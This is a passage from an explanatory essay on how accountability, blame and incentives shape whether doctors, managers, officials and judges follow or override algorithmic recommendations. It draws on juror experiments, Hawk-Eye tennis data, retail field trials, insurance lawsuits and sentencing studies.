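In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts rely on juries. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received, so neighbouring columns differ only in whether the doctor followed the AI.

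| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, following AI | Standard dose, against AI | High dose, following AI | High dose, against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In the first study, following the AI raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points for either treatment, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who receives unusual advice can follow the AI or give the standard dose, but not both. Rejecting such advice therefore didn't make the doctor safer, and in 2020 it made the rating slightly worse.

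The later US study found the same pattern, but following the AI made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the question was also worded differently. Among German adults, the AI's agreement clearly helped the doctor only if the doctor gave the standard dose, while among German physicians it clearly helped only if the doctor gave the high dose.

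These ratings support the assumption that a mistake made against the AI's advice brings more blame than the same mistake made with it. They don't show how large Δ is in practice, because ratings are not verdicts and nearly every group placed the doctor above the midpoint of the scale. Participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, so when the doctor had rejected the advice, they could easily infer that the AI had been right.

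A more common case arises in radiology, when the software flags something on a scan and the radiologist dismisses it. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The five versions ranged from no mention of AI to various amounts of information about it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found the abnormality, but this effect shrank when they learned the AI's error rates (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). A jury that knows how often the software raises false alarms can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a warning.

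A radiologist's reading routine also affects how people assign blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist disagreed. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it. The final decision and the harm were identical, so participants were crediting the radiologist for how the decision was reached. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

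None of these experiments observed doctors at work. They measure the blame doctors could expect, which may differ from the blame they do expect. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of liability if harm occurs. A doctor who is confident the advice is dangerous may reduce that risk by rejecting the advice, even if jurors would judge the rejection more harshly.

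### Being overruled in public

Tennis offers evidence of how professionals act when a machine can expose their mistakes. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed. Officials decide first and the machine may overrule them, which is the reverse of how a doctor uses AI advice.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's professional matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could identify mistaken calls in both periods, including those nobody challenged.

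Officials became more likely to call close balls "in". Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points.

A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, play continues, and the reversal only settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so when it is reversed the umpire must judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed, which can start a second argument. In terms of the earlier model, the officials shifted their threshold away from the mistake with worse personal consequences for them.

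Changes within matches fit this explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, officials called more of the later close balls in, and after it overturned an "in" call, they called fewer in. The first response was 8.9 points larger per reversal. But players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care because they knew a machine would correct them. Within 100 mm of the line, the overall rate of mistakes was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. (Earlier versions of the paper reported an improvement, but the November 2026 revision does not.) On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, however, which are the hardest calls, the rate of mistakes rose by 7.3 points.

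Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials' wrong "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2 and their wrong "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3, before any corrections. That looks like an improvement if the two mistakes are equally harmful. But if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the change in officials' behaviour makes review less valuable than it would have been had they kept calling as before. A ratio that large would not be surprising in medicine or criminal justice.

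The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. Among events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically clear. Baseball offers some support. Major League Baseball adopted a similar challenge system for balls and strikes in 2026, and *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,447 challenges, of which 54% succeeded. After a successful challenge, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the strike zone where they had been wrong, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. That looks more like a reaction to a public correction than a lasting gain in skill.

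### Sharing the blame and hiding the help

Taking advice can give an operator someone to blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested whether an AI can also take the blame. They asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. Each manager received a recommended forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI and could adjust it. The recommendation was deliberately poor, so a manager who cared only about accuracy should have changed it. Managers who missed actual sales by more than 10% had to write a justification to the board, but some were exempt if they left the recommended forecast unchanged.

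When the advice came from the human expert, this waiver cut the average adjustment from 5.05% to 2.76%, and forecast errors rose from 17.0% to 18.4%. When it came from the AI, the average adjustment was 5.18% without the waiver and 5.99% with it. Managers seem to have been willing to use a person's advice, but not software's, to avoid blame, although those who felt at ease with AI adjusted its advice less. The evidence is thin because only 56 managers had the waiver, the difference between the two advisers was borderline (p = 0.059), and the rise in errors could well be due to chance.

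The juror studies suggest that, at least in medicine, an AI can offer more protection from blame than these managers expected. Operators respond to the blame they expect, and the managers in the experiment had to guess whether a board would accept "the software recommended it" as an excuse.

People who have to justify a decision can also find an algorithm more attractive, because the algorithm seems impartial. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online participants to estimate the value of a house, gave them an estimate 6% below their own from an algorithm or a human estate agent, and let them revise. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate (0) towards the advice (1). Someone who starts at $300,000, sees an estimate of $282,000 and settles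 on $291,000 has a weight of 0.5.

Participants who were deciding whether to sell gave the algorithm's estimate an average weight of 0.53. Those who had to report the value on a loan application, which a lender would examine, gave it 0.72. Other participants also learned that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate. This information raised the average weight to 0.65 for the sale but made no difference for the loan application, where it was 0.70. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of estimates that are inaccurate.

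The house in the experiment had no true value, so nobody can tell whether the extra reliance was a mistake. The two situations also differ in more than scrutiny, because a loan applicant may worry about overstating the value, which is a reason to accept a lower estimate. Participants facing the lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.44).

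Relying on AI can itself look bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through an online labour platform to sort images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's assessment helped decide which 30% would receive an offer of more work at double the pay. The evaluator saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be in the same task, again with the AI's help.

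Workers adopted the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when their switching was visible, compared with 30.5% when it was not, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong records did not help.

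The workers had reason to fear being judged for using the AI, which they mostly thought would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. When Almog later asked some of them to rate others for the same job, they marked people down for using it. Adopting the AI's advice three more times lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. The raters had no financial reason to do this, because their pay depended on the later accuracy of the person they were paired with. Almog also cites a university survey by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their use of AI. This suggests that some people avoid being judged by hiding the AI's help instead of refusing it.

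Together, these experiments help explain the direction of the effect. Operators have a reason to follow an algorithm when their audience values objectivity, and to resist it when their audience values independent judgement. A principal who starts tracking how often operators agree with an AI should expect the tracking to change how often they agree. NaviHealth's case managers had reason to agree more and Almog's freelancers had reason to agree less, in both cases for reasons unrelated to whether the AI was right in the case at hand.

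### The moral crumple zone

In the cases so far, the operator could have decided differently. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens when the operator hardly had that choice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

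One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, and they made the accident worse. Early accounts focused on their errors, although the panel's design had misled them. Another case is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. They made real mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

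Operators can't reduce this kind of blame by working better, so they have reason to leave the job or to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The developer or employer escapes part of the consequences of a bad design and has less reason to fix it. Many radiologists expect to bear this blame. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of how AI may affect stress in the profession, cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes. Another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

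Elish's argument that blame falls on the nearest person rests on case histories, which can show that this happens but not how often. The juror studies complicate the argument a little, since participants were more lenient towards a doctor who had followed bad AI advice, but they rated only the doctor. An experiment that let jurors divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer would be a better test.

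### Can accountability make operators more careful?

A principal might still be able to use blame well, even if it can distort decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Some students expected to have to justify afterwards either their overall performance or a particular part of it. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

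The result supports part of the effort account of missed errors, because telling people what they would have to justify gave them no new skill or information. It should also concern employers who hold staff accountable mainly for speed. But the participants were students in a short simulation, and the interview they expected afterward was less serious than a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing.

The effect of accountability also depends on when operators learn they must explain themselves and what they must explain. They may answer for results (outcome accountability) or for how they decided, whatever the result (process accountability). Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that accountability encourages open-minded thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People should learn before they decide that they will have to explain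 themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and cares more about the process than the outcome. They also shouldn't know the audience's own view, because people tend to say what they know an audience wants to hear.

Most of the blame in this section fails that test. A malpractice jury sees only cases that ended in harm, and Aschauer's managers had to explain only a large miss. Both arrangements leave the operator free to neglect checking as long as the AI is right, and both make the most defensible decision attractive when the AI may be wrong. Process accountability could do better. For example, a supervisor could pick closed files at random and ask what evidence the operator had looked at. In principal-agent terms, this adds a signal about effort that the result alone does not contain. But operators can learn to make their process look good, and the approach also fails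 if the supervisor regards agreeing with the AI as the correct process.

Under a common form of process accountability, operators must give a written reason whenever they override the AI. These reasons can reveal private information that would improve the software, but the requirement also makes overrides rarer. Aschauer and colleagues cite Fildes and Goodwin (2007), who found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. This reduction helps if most of the lost adjustments were whims, but does harm if they reflected something the forecaster knew.

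McLaughlin and Spiess include a variant of their model that fits this rule, in which every override carries a fixed cost d, even if it proves right. When the AI recommends a test, the doctor's threshold for skipping it becomes (c_I − d)/(c_I + c_II). With the earlier costs of 1 and 4, a form that takes time and annoyance equivalent to d = 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%, as much as the penalty of 5 for a mistaken override. If d exceeds 1, the doctor orders the test even when certain that the patient is healthy, which a penalty for mistakes would never cause.

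The distortion arises because the doctor has to give reasons only for overriding the AI. If following the AI required an equally demanding explanation, d would apply to both choices and the threshold would return to 20%. Explaining every decision would take too long in most jobs, but a principal could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, before the operator knows whether they will disagree with the AI. It would be difficult to keep the explanations equally demanding, because an operator can write "I agree with the recommendation" in five seconds. Asking operators to name the evidence for their decision, whether or not they followed the AI, would make the effort more nearly equal.

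## What happens in companies when staff are rewarded for something else?

In an experiment, researchers can set the operator's reward and usually know the right answer. In a company, operators have more at stake than pay, including their workload, relations with customers and the boss's opinion, and researchers often have to infer the right answer from sales or profit. Retailers provide much of the evidence because they use software to order, stock and price thousands of products and later learn what sold. Each case depends on what the operator stood to gain, what the software was designed to achieve, and whose choice served the company better.

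### Moving deliveries to quieter days

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations at five branches of a supermarket chain. An automated system proposed orders that would minimize costs, which store managers could change. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

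The system left out the cost of handling goods in the store, so to head office this could look like managers making their own week easier. Suppose ordering a case two days early adds 5 cents to the cost of holding stock, but unpacking it on a busy Saturday instead of a Thursday costs 20 cents more in labour. Software that counts only the cost of holding stock will schedule the case for Saturday. A manager who orders early seems to waste 5 cents but saves the company 15 cents overall. The system also left out the extra sales a store can make when its shelves are better stocked.

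How far managers moved an order depended on factors such as the product's case size relative to its average sales, the available shelf space and the uncertainty of demand. One would expect this from people managing a real constraint, since a case that arrives early has to fit on the shelf. In an earlier version of the study, released in 2007, van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that the managers "add value".

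Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. The managers had largely been making up for an incomplete calculation, and correcting it was better than paying them to follow it. But the study infers the managers' reasons from their orders, so some of the changes may have helped only the managers. A manager who has to handle Saturday's work but doesn't pay for the stock could easily order too much too early.

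### Merchants and their suppliers

Merchants at a US car parts retailer, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, received a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal. They rejected more than half of its recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer tested these overrides to learn whether the merchants were acting out of pride or knew something the tool did not.

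In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, a retailer followed its merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of the products were mature or in decline.

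The merchants' private information probably explains the difference. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and buy them from the manufacturers. A merchant who talks to those manufacturers can learn which parts are selling before the retailer has any sales history. For an older part, the retailer's sales history already contains most of the relevant information.

The experiment does not show why merchants kept so many old products. They may have trusted their instincts too much, or they may have wanted to avoid disappointing suppliers whose goodwill they needed. Only the second explanation involves a conflict of incentives, but both would produce the same losses.

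*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. This does not contradict the worse result of the earlier experiment, because these merchants were adjusting an input rather than vetoing a final recommendation.

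Even a merchant with real information can make a forecast worse. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues call the algorithm's error ε (its forecast minus true demand) and the merchant's adjustment η. The variance of the final error is then

σ_ε² + σ_η² + 2cov(ε, η)

The middle term is the noise that the adjustments add. The last term is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. Adjusting therefore reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −σ_η²/2. In the experiment, the middle term was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance changed by 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768. The merchants removed more error than they introduced. If the covariance had been half as strong, their adjustments would still have contained information, but they would have made the forecasts less accurate.

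### Pressure from store owners

Operators can also face pressure from people who have no formal authority over them. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store can hold about 25,000 of them. A model recommended what each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it.

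In one product category, the managers overrode about 48% of the model's recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, which implies that roughly four in five overrides were mistakes. Overrides were more useful for new products and for parts with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide.

Some of the stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners. Managers reported that the independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers were no more likely to override the model for these stores than for the company's own, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the model's recommendation, compared with 7% for company stores. Stocking decisions got worse because managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

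Whether each of these decisions was wrong depends partly on whose interests count. An owner who is short of cash may sensibly refuse a part that is likely to sell eventually. The retailer wants the sale and would call the same refusal a mistake. The manager deals with both and has to keep working with the owner.

Choi and colleagues suggest changing the owners' incentives, for example by selling parts on consignment, so that the owner pays only once a part has sold. That would remove much of the owner's reason to object, and with it the pressure on the manager. Keeping managers and owners apart would be cruder and would lose information. *AI or human decisions which is best in predictive analytics*, a report on the same research by the accountancy body AICPA & CIMA, notes that analysts who engaged more with independent owners made better choices about when to override.

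### Zara's managers were paid for the right thing

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara often overrode its pricing software, even though the software and their incentive pay had the same goal. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined the company's end-of-season sales, in which a manager for each country cuts prices week by week. Zara introduced a tool that recommended the prices that would maximize revenue, and the managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated. A 2008 pilot had increased revenue from the sales by 5.8%, and the company expected managers to follow the tool voluntarily.

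In the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61% of the recommended prices. Managers of franchises, which other firms own, accepted 46%. When they deviated, both groups more often set a lower price than a higher one. Managers often cut a price that the tool had recommended leaving alone.

The managers were still following an old rule of thumb to cut the price of anything that would not sell out before the sale ended. That can lose money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and could sell 70 at €60 or all 100 at €40. The lower price brings in €4,000 and the higher one €4,200, but the higher one leaves 30 coats visibly unsold. For each extra week a product was expected to take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to reject the recommended price.

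Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the deviations to attachment to the old rule, the visibility of unsold stock and the mental work of setting hundreds of prices, and conclude that misaligned incentives did not cause them. The mental work is also an incentive problem in a broader sense, because the manager did all the work of setting a better price but received only a share of the revenue. Once two groups of products had the same price, company rules kept them together for the rest of the sale, so merging groups saved work every week. Managers of Zara's own stores deviated more when they had more prices to set, and managers who deviated tended to merge more groups than the tool recommended.

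Franchise managers with more prices to set deviated slightly less from the tool's recommendations, possibly to save effort. Wanting less work can therefore lead one operator to override the software and another to accept whatever it recommends.

Zara tried two changes to the tool's screen. In summer 2011 it began showing managers their revenue from the sale as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price, which had no clear effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so that they had something to compare the current one with. The share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted then rose by about 9.5 percentage points.

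Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomized comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchises with Zara's own stores, whose managers had helped design the changes and may also have responded to them. Acceptance rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least and fell by nearly 5 among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of both shifts is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high figures to move back towards the average.

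Still, the second change gave managers a better way to interpret their results but no new reward. If it caused the improvement, many of them had lacked understanding rather than motivation. A higher commission on revenue might have had little effect on a manager who believed that empty shelves meant a successful sale.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, also improved decisions by changing what staff saw. For each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, they built a model that learned that person's pricing policy, then showed it to them as they priced new quotes. Profit on those quotes rose by 11%, even though the model lacked the salesperson's private information. The gain came from salespeople applying their own policies more consistently. Salespeople did better than the model on unusual or complex quotes.

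Consulting workers may also make them more willing to follow an algorithm. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a vending-machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once it used their own forecasts.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Personal motives can influence hiring managers more, because they have to work with the people they choose and may like some applicants for reasons that do not help the firm. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations.

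Testing job applicants increased the time new employees stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave sooner because that person will be more productive. Hoffman and colleagues tested this at a subset of firms that recorded output per hour, and concluded that this trade-off was unlikely to explain the result. But they compared managers with one another, which does not show that every exception was a mistake, and a manager who makes only a few exceptions a year may have excellent reasons for all of them.

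Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are "biased or mistaken". NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the research, also mentions both poor judgement and preferences that do not match the firm's interests. The difference matters a great deal when designing incentives, because a bonus for keeping staff might stop a manager from hiring friends but would do less to change the choices of one who honestly believes that a confident interview predicts a loyal employee. Limiting exceptions to the test would reduce both problems, but it would also prevent good exceptions.

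### What an override rate can show

Companies can easily count how often staff override a system, but the count is not a reliable measure of oversight. The 2025 experiment with merchants shows that companies can't safely infer rubber-stamping from a very low override rate or stubbornness from a very high one. The table below uses results from the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. The effect on profit is the difference between letting merchants adjust the forecasts and full automation, in standard deviations.

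| Products | Share with an override | Average size of the change | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, high margin | 81.6% | 16.7% | +0.118 |
| Established products, low margin | 79.1% | 12.9% | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Large suppliers' products, high margin | 72.9% | 13.9% | +0.282 |
| Large suppliers' products, low margin | 72.1% | 11.8% | −0.016 (not significant) |

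Merchants overrode the forecasts for high-margin and low-margin products almost equally often, but their adjustments increased profit only for the high-margin ones. The 20% of products with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the overall gain. In three of the lower tenths by margin, the adjustments reduced profit.

Kesavan and colleagues use a product's margin as a proxy for the merchants' motivation, because more money depends on getting a high-margin product right. The result fits the models of effort, in which people take more care when errors matter more to them. Merchants may also have known more about the products that earned the most. Either way, the number of overrides contained almost no information about their quality.

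A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If staff override 2% of recommendations, the software may be excellent, the staff may not be checking them, or they may expect trouble if they disagree. The rate is more useful alongside results. In the hiring study, the length of time new hires stayed revealed a problem, because among managers who faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

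Testing overrides means finding out what would have happened without them. The car-parts retailer did this by ignoring its merchants in randomly chosen stores. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two experiments that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran at Zalando, an online retailer whose algorithms price most of its products. The experiments covered more than 700,000 products. One of them blocked managers' overrides only on products where a forecast of the profit margin predicted that the overrides would do badly.

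In medicine or insurance, independent experts can review a random sample of decisions, including those in which the operator agreed with the software. This is the nearest ethical equivalent to ignoring a random half of doctors' objections to see which patients suffer.

### When the employer gains from agreement

Retailers lose money when their staff make bad decisions, so they have a reason to find out which overrides help. A health insurer, by contrast, saves money when it wrongly denies a claim, unless the patient appeals. It may benefit from having a person review each denial even if the review changes nothing, since the reviewer's signature can satisfy the law and reassure customers.

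Case managers at NaviHealth had to keep patients' stays close to the lengths projected by a program called nH Predict. In November 2023, patients' families sued the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgement, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. UnitedHealth replied that the program is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

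In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The company had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the contract claim concerns whether they did. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The 90% figure is also weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed.

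In March 2023, Rucker, Armstrong and Maya Miller reported that Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who could sign the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

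Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. However, patients could still receive a bill. Members sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

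Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A doctor cannot exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so any claims that needed it did not get it. Other claims may have needed none because the plan plainly did not cover that test for that diagnosis, and for those the doctor's signature added nothing to the program's result. The 1.2-second figure alone does not show which kind of claim was more common, but in both cases the company got little review from its doctors.

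Outsiders can look for signs that an employer values its reviewers' judgement. Such an employer gives reviewers time to read the file, does not count justified disagreements against them, and checks some of the cases in which they agreed with the software, where a careless reviewer's mistakes would otherwise stay hidden. Former staff say NaviHealth did count justified disagreements against its case managers. Paying them more for accurate decisions could not have solved that problem while the company measured accuracy by agreement with the program.

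## What do judges and public officials do with algorithmic recommendations?

A retailer that dislikes how its managers use a pricing tool can change their commission. A legislature that wants judges to use a risk score has fewer options, because judges' salaries don't depend on what they decide and the law protects their discretion. Social workers who screen reports of child abuse are in a similar position. These officials still have their own interests and their own views about what justice or a child's welfare requires. They often have only minutes for a case, and one bad outcome can bring public criticism or make an elected judge lose the next election.

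Judges are criticized mostly for releasing defendants who then commit crimes, because nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Many judges interviewed for Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) described this imbalance. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that relying on a score is risky too, because a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the judge who uses it.

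An official's reasons for departing from a score are hard to infer from the decision alone. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old whom the software rates as high risk. The judge may wrongly believe that the defendant is harmless, may know that he has just started drug treatment, or may accept that he will probably reoffend but consider prison too harsh at his age. Feedback might correct a mistaken belief, and a good system would preserve private information such as the drug treatment. But better predictions won't settle a disagreement about justice between the judge and whoever adopted the score.

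### The people who adopt a system and the people who apply it

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) present *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* as a study of the principal-agent problem. They call the principal the strategic decision-maker and the operator the practical decision-maker. The strategic decision-maker, such as a legislature or the head of an employment service, chooses the algorithm to serve a social goal. The practical decision-maker is the official who sees the recommendation and decides an individual case.

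The main example is an algorithm that predicts which job seekers will find work and recommends who should receive training. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the employment service has no control over the result, whichever algorithm it buys. Even a low limit on overrides can leave caseworkers with substantial control. Suppose the algorithm recommends training for 100 of 1,000 job seekers and caseworkers may change 5% of all decisions. They can use those 50 changes to withdraw training from 25 people and give it to 25 others, which reallocates a quarter of the places.

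Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even with a limit on overrides, the strategic decision-maker can choose the wrong algorithm by ignoring how officials will use it. One remedy is to choose the algorithm that performs best under the most damaging overrides the limit allows. This rule is very cautious, since few caseworkers are trying to defeat their employer's policy.

Some of the conflict comes from poor communication. Even a caseworker who could perfectly predict who will find a job wouldn't know whether the service wants to maximize employment or encourage a particular group to gain qualifications. Caseworkers serving different groups may also need to coordinate to meet a goal for the whole population. More information would help in both cases, without changing anyone's rewards.

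### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to divert a large share of low-risk offenders from jail or prison, but judges still made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's influence by comparing defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, though they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended.

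To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but total incarceration hardly changed. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges used their discretion to spare many young people whom the risk score classed as high risk from incarceration. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the rise was 15 points.

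The judges probably knew that young offenders are riskier, because the score already took age into account. In the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". If they are right, earlier studies that treated every release of a risky young defendant as a prediction error overestimated how often judges make such errors, and so how much an algorithm could improve on their decisions.

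The same data also show sentencing differences that are much harder to defend as a view of justice. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compare defendants who had the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence under the guidelines. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than others. Judges may have known something about these cases that isn't in the data, but systematic departures from a score can come from prejudice as well as from a view of justice.

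The score was also a weak predictor of reoffending. Given a randomly chosen person who reoffended and another who didn't, the Virginia score ranks the reoffender as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more elaborate model that Stevenson and Doleac built did so only 59% of the time. A judge who gave the score little weight therefore lost little information.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of the sentencing score Pennsylvania introduced in 2020, found that judges largely ignored it. The study's explanation has less to do with judges' principles than with organizational factors, including local habits about pre-sentence reports and poor communication with judges.

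Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, and here the commission that designed it wanted longer sentences for those at high risk. The score could only raise the recommended range, but average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, because they could point to it as a second opinion if the person reoffended. They didn't test this explanation directly.

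### Cover for lenient bail decisions in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's bail law allowed a better test. Court officers there were already telephoning judges soon after an arrest to describe the case before 2011. They could mention whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same, so the main change was the recommendation attached to its result.

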